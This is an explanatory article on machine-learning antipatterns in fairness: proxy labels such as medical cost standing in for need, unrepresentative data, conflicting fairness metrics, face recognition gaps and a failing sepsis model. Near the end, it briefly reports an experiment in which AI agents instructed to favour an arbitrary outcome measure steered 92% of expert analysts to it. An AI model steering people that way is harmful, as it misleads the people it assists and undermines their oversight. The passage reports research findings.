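# Common machine-learning antipatterns that produce unethical outcomes: spurious correlations, inaccurate data and proxy variables

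## How a predictive model is built and where it goes wrong

A predictive model is a computer program that uses recorded information about a person to estimate something unknown, such as whether they will repay a loan. In machine learning, the program derives its rules for making that estimate from past cases with known outcomes, instead of following rules written by hand. Lenders, employers, insurers, hospitals and courts use such models to decide, or help decide, who gets credit, a job, treatment or release before trial. A good model can improve on human judgment. Gates, Perry and Zorn found in 2002 that automated mortgage underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate, a result that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning. Bad models tend to fail in a few familiar ways, and software engineers call such recurring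 mistakes antipatterns.

### Antipatterns

An *antipattern* is a common and tempting way of solving a recurring problem that does more harm than good, although practitioners know a better way. The programmer Andrew Koenig coined the word in 1995 as a counterpart to "design patterns", the established solutions that programmers reuse, and the 1998 book *AntiPatterns* made it popular. The Agile Alliance, an association of software practitioners, quotes Koenig's definition of an antipattern in its glossary as "something that looks superficially like a solution, but isn't one". The Alliance counts a bad practice as an antipattern only if it looks appropriate at first and a known, repeatable alternative exists.

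Hays McCormick, who co-wrote the book, later helped bring the idea into machine learning as a co-author of *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (Muralidhar, Muthiah and colleagues, 2021), which catalogues nine antipatterns from models at the bank BNY Mellon. As is typical, its headings concern whether a model works and keeps working rather than whom it harms. In *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems*, Bogner, Verdecchia and Gerostathopoulos (2021) identified 72 distinct antipatterns in 21 studies and classed four of them as ethical. They also observed that a system can meet every technical requirement and still leave ethical concerns unaddressed.

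Two of those four come from an *AI Magazine* article by Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University. *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019) lists ten antipatterns in deployed systems. In six of them, builders learn from the past without remembering its context, rely on spurious correlations, forget that the people they learn from may be malicious, reuse systems in contexts the designers never foresaw, use inaccurate data, or use the data they have rather than the data they need. In the other four, vendors and owners resist outside review, fail to measure the social impact of what they deploy, poorly define the human's role in the decision, or provide transparency without saying who is accountable.

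The sections below cover the four antipatterns that arise in building the model: forgotten context, spurious correlations, inaccurate data, and convenient data used in place of the right data. They separately discuss features that stand in for race or sex, which Matthews includes under forgotten context, and end with social impact. Matthews gives examples of each antipattern but doesn't count how often it occurs, so readers can use the list to look for these mistakes but not to judge how common they are.

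### The steps, with a lender as the example

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) explains model building using the example of an imaginary lender that wants a model to help approve loans.

The lender first has to decide what to predict. It wants to know who is creditworthy, but nobody can observe creditworthiness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe it as a construct that came out of the business of lending, not a property people have. So the lender picks an outcome it has on record, such as whether a person repaid an earlier loan. The outcome the model learns to predict is the *label*. A label that stands in for what the builder wants to know, as medical cost has stood in for illness, is a *proxy label*. A flaw in the label is more certain to do damage than a flaw elsewhere in the data, because it necessarily pulls the predictions away from their intended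 target.

The lender next chooses the past cases used to build the model, called the *training data*. It might draw them from residents of its state, earlier applicants or people with credit cards, and each choice leaves some people out. The lender also can't learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, because it has repayment records only for those it approved. Outcomes that exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through are called *selective labels*.

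The lender then collects *features* for each person. These are the pieces of information the model uses to make its prediction, such as debt history, number of credit cards, income and occupation. Preparing them takes judgment, for example when someone fills gaps in a credit history with estimates or groups a dozen medical specialties under "physician".

Most builders leave out race and sex, which are *protected attributes*, characteristics on which the law restricts discrimination. But Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that hiding an attribute does not stop machine learning from effectively recreating it from the others. In a segregated city, for example, a ZIP code carries a good deal of information about race. A *proxy feature* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute, and so lets a model treat groups differently without having the attribute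 itself.

The word "proxy" has two senses, and people who discuss these systems often confuse them. A proxy label is a poor substitute for what the builder wants to predict, while a proxy feature is an unintended substitute for something the builder meant to leave out. A model can have either without the other, and deleting a suspicious feature does not fix a bad label.

The lender then divides the data. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data on 600 of 1,000 people is used for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model, and 300 for the final test, untouched until then. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible, using any pattern that improves the match. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that a learning algorithm has no general way to distinguish knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from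 stereotypes, such as the idea that girls like pink. It also cannot identify a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the training data but should not guide the decision, because it arises from chance, from the way the cases were selected, or from a hidden cause behind both feature and label.

The final test is useful only if the test cases resemble the people the model will meet. Muralidhar and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will leave a bank. Because few customers leave, builders often generate extra examples of leavers for training. When the team did this before setting the test cases aside, 83% of the customers the model marked as leavers were leavers. When it set the test cases aside first, the figure was 48%. The paper attributes the difference to information leaking from the training cases into the test, but most of it seems to come from the share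 of leavers in each test set. The extra examples had made leavers half of the first test set, against 16% of the second. The model wrongly marked 17% of the staying customers as leavers in both versions, but when leavers are rarer, the same error rate produces more false alarms for every correct one.

A tested model produces a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for the risk of default, and the lender must choose a *threshold* above which it refuses the loan. Google's *Analysis traps*, a guide for practitioners, explains that a higher threshold gives fewer false positives (here, people refused who would have repaid) and more false negatives (people approved who will default), while a lower one does the reverse. Applicants are more concerned about false positives, and the lender about false negatives. Someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to avoid one bad loan,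 because the data can't settle that question.

The lender then acts on the scores, which changes the world the model describes. People the lender refuses never get the chance to repay, so the next round of training data will lack them too. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's decisions shape the data for its next training. Other people's reactions to a prediction can also create a loop. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that if a property website publishes a low predicted price for a house, the prediction is likely to put off buyers and so lower the sale price.

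### Seven places where harm enters

Suresh and Guttag sort harms by the step that produces them. *Historical bias* comes from injustice in the world, even when the data record the world perfectly. *Representation bias* comes from a sample with too few people from some groups. *Measurement bias* comes from a label or feature that is a poor proxy for its target, or a worse proxy for some groups than for others. *Aggregation bias* comes from using a single model for groups that differ in how features relate to outcomes. *Learning bias* arises when training choices widen gaps in performance. *Evaluation bias* arises when the benchmark data do not resemble the people the model will judge. *Deployment bias* arises when people use the model for a problem it was not meant to solve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still uses this scheme and extends it to nine sources, with feedback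 among the additions.

The seven categories overlap heavily with Matthews's list on data problems. His "forgotten context" is close to historical bias, and "convenient data" usually involves measurement or representation bias. But the seven include no separate category for spurious correlation or for vendors who resist review, and Matthews has no heading for the choice of what training should optimize.

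Sorting problems by the step where they arise helps identify the remedy. Suresh and Guttag give a hypothetical example of a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A co-worker has a model that rates applicants for laboratory jobs and gives women low ratings. He also adds many more records of women, but his model does not improve, because it learns from ratings given by human assessors and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones. The reasoning is sound, and it shows why collecting more data is not the right response to every complaint about a model. Suresh and Guttag decline to supply a checklist of fixes because it would suggest a general solution where none exists.

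### When an error becomes an injustice

Every model makes errors, so error alone doesn't make an outcome unethical. It matters a great deal who the errors affect. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that a reported error rate of 5% can hide a model that performs terribly for a minority. In the extreme case, the model could be wrong about every member of a minority that makes up 5% of the population and right about everyone else.

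Less extreme cases are harder to see. Suppose that the lender tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers from two groups, with these (invented) results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| Defaulted (true cases) | 80 | 40 |
| Repaid | 720 | 160 |
| Flagged as likely to default | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged correctly | 64 | 32 |
| Flagged wrongly | 96 | 48 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40% | 40% |
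| Share of true cases found | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 30% |

The model is right about 83% of the borrowers overall. In each group, 40% of the people it flagged defaulted, and it found four out of five defaulters. On those figures, the lender could call the model even-handed. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. Here, that is 96 of the 720 who repaid in group A (13%) and 48 of the 160 who repaid in group B (30%), so a reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused. All these figures are correct, and the false positive rates differ because default is twice as common in group B. The same conflict between measures arises when testing a model before use.

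Another measure is *calibration*, which requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. If "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only scores, this model is calibrated for the people it flags but not for the rest, among whom 2.5% of group A and 6.7% of group B defaulted. The model also flags 20% of group A and 40% of group B, so it fails what Google's glossary of fairness terms calls *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates whether or not the groups differ on average in the outcome. In law, *disparate impact* means a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, so a gap of this kind isn't enough to show disparate impact, which also depends on whether the practice is justified.

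An accurate model can also cause harm by repeating an old injustice. Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which neighborhoods would get free same-day delivery. In 2016, David Ingold and Spencer Soper of Bloomberg found that in many US cities, Black residents were less than half as likely as White residents to live in one of those neighborhoods. Amazon answered that the system weighed cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan are concerned that, because American cities have a history of racial segregation, a service distributed along the same lines may help prolong the inequality, whether or not anyone intended the gap. They remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favored ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. They would ask whether a disparity is harmful and whether it is justified, neither of which can be determined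 by measuring the model's accuracy.

Most software improves because its users run into faults and complain. Matthews argues that this may not happen with software used to judge people, because the organization that buys it may have different interests from the people being judged. Those people often cannot see the data about them and may not even know that a decision was made. A defendant who reports an error in criminal-justice software may be told that only the guilty complain. Matthews proposes using some of the labor saved by automation to staff teams that investigate such reports, can change the outcome, and are rewarded for each fault they find.

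## Choosing what the model should predict

Data scientists use the term *problem formulation* for turning an aim, such as hiring good employees or helping the patients who need it most, into a label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing a prediction algorithm. Their study of a health care algorithm is the standard example of a choice that looks sensible but goes wrong.

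### From an aim to a label

The label at hand is often the wrong one because organizations keep records to run their business. An insurer, for example, logs every payment because it has to pay the bills. Payments can be a poor measure of who is ill, but they are a tempting label for illness because the log is complete, precise and free to reuse. Matthews's antipattern of using the data one has instead of the data one needs often starts with this choice of label.

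A builder can look for a bad label before training anything. The first step is to describe the quantity wanted in ordinary words, without looking at what the database holds, including whom it concerns, over what period, and what decision it assumes. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, give the example of a child-welfare hotline, whose workers need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do *not* investigate. The hotline's records also cover children it did investigate, some of whom did better because of the help they got. A model trained on all the records can mark such children as low-risk and so direct help away from the children who benefit from it.

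The builder then lists the recorded outcomes that could stand for that quantity, including ones that would take effort to obtain. An employer might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this label would put them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues in other respects. Output, length of service and supervisors' ratings could each rank the same staff differently, but the employer won't notice if it lists only one outcome.

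For each candidate target, the builder asks what has to happen before a real case gets recorded. Someone with diabetes, for example, has to see a doctor and take a test before being diagnosed. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, warn that a model trained only on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a person with diabetes could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. Adding the results of a blood test given to everyone in the sample largely avoids the problem.

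The gap between a label and what it stands for can be tolerable in one place and not in another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses a record of homelessness services as the label for homelessness. People who sleep in their cars or on friends' sofas don't appear in that record. The builders accept the label because most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter. They count use over 12 months so that the period always includes a winter. In a warmer climate, the same label would miss people who never use a shelter.

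A record can also include more than the model is meant to predict. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but its label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that independent investigations later found disparities in the algorithm's errors by disability, age and other attributes. Arrests are an inaccurate record of crime because they include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest.

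Finally, the builder compares each label, group by group, with a measure that doesn't share its weaknesses. They can check whether people with the same label differ by group on the independent measure, or whether people who are equal on that measure differ by group on the label. The measure doesn't have to exist for everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels by race. It needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of three health care labels.

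Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give the idea a precise form. Let *Y* be the quantity wanted, *L* the label and *A* the group. When the quantity gives rise to the label, as illness gives rise to medical cost, they treat the label as unbiased if

P(*L* | *Y*, *A*) = P(*L* | *Y*).

Among equally ill people, knowing someone's race should not help you predict their costs. A label can be wrong about many individuals and still meet this condition, as long as it is wrong in the same way for every group.

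They also explain why the check needs an outside measure. Testing a model against its own biased label can hide the unfairness, and trying to make the model fairer on that label, for instance by fitting a separate model for each group, can make it less fair on the quantity that matters.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long faced the same problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or social class directly either. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' methods into machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*. A *construct* is something a person wants to measure but can't observe, an *operationalization* is a way of turning it into numbers, and *construct validity* is how well the numbers capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms researchers have blamed on unfair algorithms result directly from a mismatch between the construct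 and its operationalization, and that computer scientists tend to overlook the mismatch because they treat the measurement as the construct itself.

A measure should first of all be repeatable, which they call *reliability*. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rates teachers by changes in their students' test scores. It is extremely unlikely that his teaching changed that much in a year, so the score was probably picking up something else. Jacobs and Wallach then divide construct validity into seven aspects:

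| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | If income stands for social status, a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Medical cost reflects access to care as well as health |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | The teacher Sarah Wysocki got a low test-based score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
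| Discriminant validity | Does it track something it shouldn't? | A measure of social status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Black and White patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already have reason to believe about the construct? | Students from wealthy families have low incomes but better health than income alone would suggest |
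| Consequential validity | What happens to people when someone uses it? | Schools "teach to the test" when scores decide teachers' jobs |

On this account, validity is a matter of degree, and a builder has to argue for it rather than check it off. Researchers disagree about whether a validity check would have caught the problem with using medical cost as a label for medical need. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) maintains that an audit before deployment, comparing each group's predictions with clinical records, would have exposed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues, in effect, that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured record of the *use* of care. Both can be right, because cost is a good measure of use but a poor measure of need. The result depends on which of the two the builder set out to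 predict and on whether anyone split the figures by group.

Coston has turned discriminant validity into a statistical test. The tester names an outcome that the model should not predict, such as race, and one or more acceptable outcomes. After recalibrating the scores to each outcome, the tester compares the average errors. The model passes only if its error on the outcome it should not predict is reliably larger than its error on every acceptable one. In an example from admissions, the model passed when that outcome was gender but not when it was race.

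A valid model can fail the test, and passing it doesn't show that the label is appropriate. For example, a model trained to predict medical costs could predict illness far better than it predicts race and still rank Black patients too low.

### Medical cost as a label for medical need

Many US health systems run *high-risk care management* programs, which give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to one of the largest of these tools. They could see its inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the later health of the people it scored.

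The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified themselves as Black and 43,539 as White. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, and its makers had left race out of the features. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

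At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so these counts would tend to understate illness among Black patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher systolic blood pressure than White patients, by 5.7 mmHg, and higher HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 0.6 percentage points. Using earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

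The share of Black patients selected would not have revealed this bias. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the software might have seemed to favor them. But they were also considerably sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated closing the gap by swapping White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but it isn't a forecast for a better model, because the swaps used illness that had actually occurred, which a model would have to predict. The swaps also only replaced White patients with Black ones, so picking the sickest patients of any race would give a different share.

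### Accurate about cost and biased about health

The software was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year, and Black and White patients with similar scores had similar spending. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore well calibrated for cost, and a fairness check based on spending would have found little disparity.

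The bias arose because care for Black patients cost less than care for similarly ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year, or $1,144 when the comparison also matched the specific conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of care a year for a White patient and $4,000 for a Black patient, and that a model predicts everyone's costs perfectly. A cut-off at $20,000 would admit White patients with four conditions, but Black patients would need five. Better cost predictions couldn't close that gap, because the model already makes no errors.

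Average spending didn't reveal the shortfall either, because it appears only when equally ill patients are compared. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker. The money also went to different kinds of care, with more spent on emergency visits and dialysis and less on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists.

Lack of insurance can't explain the shortfall, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, the demands of jobs and child care, and relations between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

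### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. For the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, they found:

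| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the group's share of all spending falls from 16.5% with the total-cost label to 14.2% with the avoidable-cost label and 12.1% with the health label. Obermeyer and colleagues regard the three models as performing about equally well. That seems too favorable for total cost, because the health label captures about a quarter less of it, which would matter to an organization that wants to find its most expensive patients.

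Doctors received background information on the patients referred to them, so they could have corrected the original scores, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the program. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. This evidence comes from one hospital, where eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, but it gives little reason to expect that human review will make up for a bad label.

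The researchers also took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, features and training process the same but replaced future cost as the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was expected because the new label included health, but a reduction this large with nothing else changed shows that much of the bias came from the label.

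### Cost as a target for a cost-saving program

Obermeyer and colleagues themselves make a reasonable case for the manufacturer's choice to predict cost. The program exists partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs could be the ones who benefit most from it. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools.

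This defense is weak because care management can't reduce every kind of cost. It works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs, and total cost isn't the best label for finding them. The patients ranked highest by a model trained to predict total cost account for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for a model trained on avoidable costs and 18.2% for one trained on health. A hospital that switched from the total-cost label to the health label would reach almost as much of the cost that the program might prevent.

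Total cost is the right label for some purposes, such as forecasting next year's budget, but not when a hospital uses the forecast to rank patients by need. This algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs.

Ideally, the model would predict how much each patient would gain from a place in the program, rather than the patient's cost or illness. This means estimating what would happen to the same person with and without the help. Health systems avoid this difficult problem by assuming that the neediest patients gain the most.

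A label based on benefit can also be biased. Coots and colleagues discuss a lung cancer screening model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income, so critics worry that the model's predictions partly reflect those conditions rather than the benefit of screening.

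### What has changed since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues planned to build better health measures into a future version of the software and hoped that other manufacturers would follow. Most such algorithms are proprietary, so it is hard to tell how many did. Five years later, Coots and colleagues still described predicting future medical expenses as a common strategy for choosing patients for these programs.

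US regulation may not force a change, since federal requirements are narrowing. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) urges the executives who buy such software to demand transparency from vendors, and provides an equity checklist to use before buying and sample contract clauses. Buyers could start by asking what label the model predicts.

Heart disease calculators have changed more visibly. The Framingham Risk Score, one of the first, predicted only coronary heart disease. It left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans, and so did the later pooled cohort equations. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure, which Coots and colleagues treat as a response to concerns about label bias.

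Mathematical corrections for biased labels also exist, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that they depend on simplifying assumptions. If a builder can get a better label, using it is usually better than correcting a biased one.

Analysts now also use AI models for part of this work. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and job training, and checked whether the code was written to predict the outcome that would occur without the intervention. When the prompt gave only general background and a description of the data, six models tested in August 2026 never wrote such code for child welfare or health care. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health care responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation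 but did not address it in the code.

A little more context in the prompt greatly improved the results. When the prompt explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models produced suitable code in 448 of 450 responses.

The experiment did not test whether AI models notice a bad proxy label, and its health care task used cost as the outcome. Builders also can't count on catching the model's mistake afterward. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which AI agents were instructed to favor a randomly assigned outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts using them chose that measure. Builders therefore have good reason to write down the quantity they want to predict before asking an AI model for code.

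### Credit scores in hiring

An organization can also get a proxy label by borrowing a score that someone else built for another purpose. A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay their debts, which is what a lender wants to know. An employer who uses one to judge job applicants is treating repayment as a stand-in for something else, perhaps whether an applicant will be careful or honest at work.

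A worker's credit record depends on wages, savings, medical bills and layoffs as well as on how careful the worker is. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that credit-scoring algorithms predict outcomes related to income and so incorporate existing disparities in employment and pay. Two equally careful people can therefore have very different scores. Someone who missed payments after losing a job will look unreliable to an employer who checks credit, and a longer search for work may lower the score further.

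To check the stand-in, the employer would have to compare credit scores with a direct record of work, such as errors made or cash missing from the till, separately for each group. It would also need records for people with poor scores, which it won't have if it has always turned them away. Supervisors' ratings are easier to get but are a weaker check, because race and gender biases affect them too. An employer hiring cashiers might argue that people in debt are more likely to steal, and that claim is at least specific enough to test against records of theft.

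## Collecting data on everyone the model will judge

A model with a sound label can still fail people who are missing from its data. Matthews treats missing cases as a common variant of using the data one has rather than the data one needs, and warns that designers satisfied with overall performance may not notice such failures. People are left out for ordinary reasons: a hospital has records only of its own patients, a telephone study includes only those who answer, and a lender can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

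### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of the people in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and wrong about 30% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%.

A low total error rate like this hides the smaller group's errors and gives the builder more reason to work on the larger group. Eliminating the larger group's errors would lower the total by 1.9 points, while eliminating the smaller group's would lower it by only 1.5, even though the model errs fifteen times as often on that group.

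Ordinary training follows the same arithmetic. It reduces the total error over all the records, so a group with 5% of the records gets 5% of the weight. If a change to the model cuts the larger group's error rate by one point and raises the smaller group's by 15, the total still falls (0.95 points gained against 0.75 lost), and training will favor the change. This conflict arises only when one rule can't suit both groups. If the features relate to the outcome in the same way for everyone, the smaller group benefits from the larger group's data, and the model may work well for both. The builder has to test the model on the smaller group to find out whether it does.

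### How many people a test needs

Testing a group separately takes more people than most builders expect. For an error rate *p* that the builder wants to estimate to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation for the number of people is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives about 140 people. If the group makes up 2% of the data, a random sample needs about 7,000 records to include that many. The imaginary lender described earlier kept 300 people for its final test, and only about six of them would come from such a group. A model that is wrong about 30% of the group would still get all six right about 12% of the time.

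Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. To estimate how many sick people a model misses, the builder needs 140 sick people from the group, so if one member in ten has the disease, the group must supply 1,400 people and the random sample must include 70,000. Splitting the data by two attributes at once, such as sex and ethnicity, makes each group even smaller. A test that finds "no significant difference" between groups may therefore mean only that one group was too small to reveal one.

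### Face analysis and face recognition

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made this kind of split testing famous with *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin tone, and ran them through three commercial products that guess a person's gender. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of the dark-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of the light-skinned men.

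These figures measure errors in guessing gender, which is face *analysis*, whereas face *recognition* decides whether two photographs show the same person. Matthews and many others cite the figures as recognition errors. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute that tests recognition algorithms, criticizes this confusion. The 2018 figures cover three products of that time and are weak evidence of how well today's software recognizes anyone.

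A face recognition system can miss a true match or report a false one. According to NIST, the leading algorithms are now very accurate, but most still have different error rates for different groups, and the gaps are much larger for false matches than for missed ones. False matches are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. One algorithm wrongly matched photographs of two different people in about one in 72 comparisons for Nigerian women over 65, and about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

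Even much smaller error rates than these matter when a system compares each photograph with a whole database. In an invented example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, the system will raise about 200 false alarms for the women and 8 for the men.

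NIST blames the uneven false matches on developers who do not train their algorithms on diverse faces or do not train them to equalize the rates. Some Chinese algorithms made more false matches on European faces in NIST's 2019 tests, which is consistent with the first explanation. Missed matches come mainly from poor photography. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of underexposed dark skin and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. Better lighting is a more natural remedy for missed matches than more training data.

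The gap between groups also varies widely by algorithm. In NIST's search test, one algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gives more chances of a false match, but this explains less than half of the larger gap. NIST advises buyers to know their algorithm and to set the matching threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. The system will then miss more true matches in every group.

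The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. Gaps in training data don't explain all of them. Police have traditionally set their systems to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, so if the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, whatever the algorithm, and an investigator has to rule them all out. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

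### Who takes part in medical studies

Doctors use *clinical decision instruments*, which are scores and rules built from past patients' data, to help with diagnosis and treatment. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 of them from MDCalc, a website where doctors look them up. Across the studies behind these instruments, 73% of participants were White and 55% male. Compared with the US population, White people were over-represented and Latino people under-represented. Some studies enrolled only one sex for a condition that affects both, as with the HAM-D scale for depression.

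The median study had 853 participants. By the arithmetic above, a group would have to make up about 16% of a study that size to supply 140 people, and many ethnic minorities make up a smaller share.

Patients who join a study can still be missing from its data. For 177 of the instruments (26%), researchers had to follow patients after the first visit to learn the outcome. The Canadian CT Head Rule, for example, left out patients the investigators couldn't reach. Patients who are poor, disabled or not fluent in the language are harder to reach by phone or bring back for a visit, so the data may underrepresent them. Only 70 of these instruments needed calls or visits for at least part of their follow-up. The others relied on existing records, which Obra and colleagues consider less prone to bias, although records may be scattered for patients who move or change doctors.

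Obra and colleagues call all this *potential* bias because they studied how researchers built the instruments and did not test whether any instrument works worse for anyone. The US population is also only a rough basis for comparison, because an instrument's data should represent the patients on whom doctors will use it. For example, the study behind the Kruis Score for irritable bowel syndrome enrolled more women than men. That suits Western countries, where the condition is more common in women, but it suits Asia less well, where the condition is equally common in both sexes.

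### Moving a model to a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

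Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and got an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It was also little help to the staff, because only 7% of the sepsis patients were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics.

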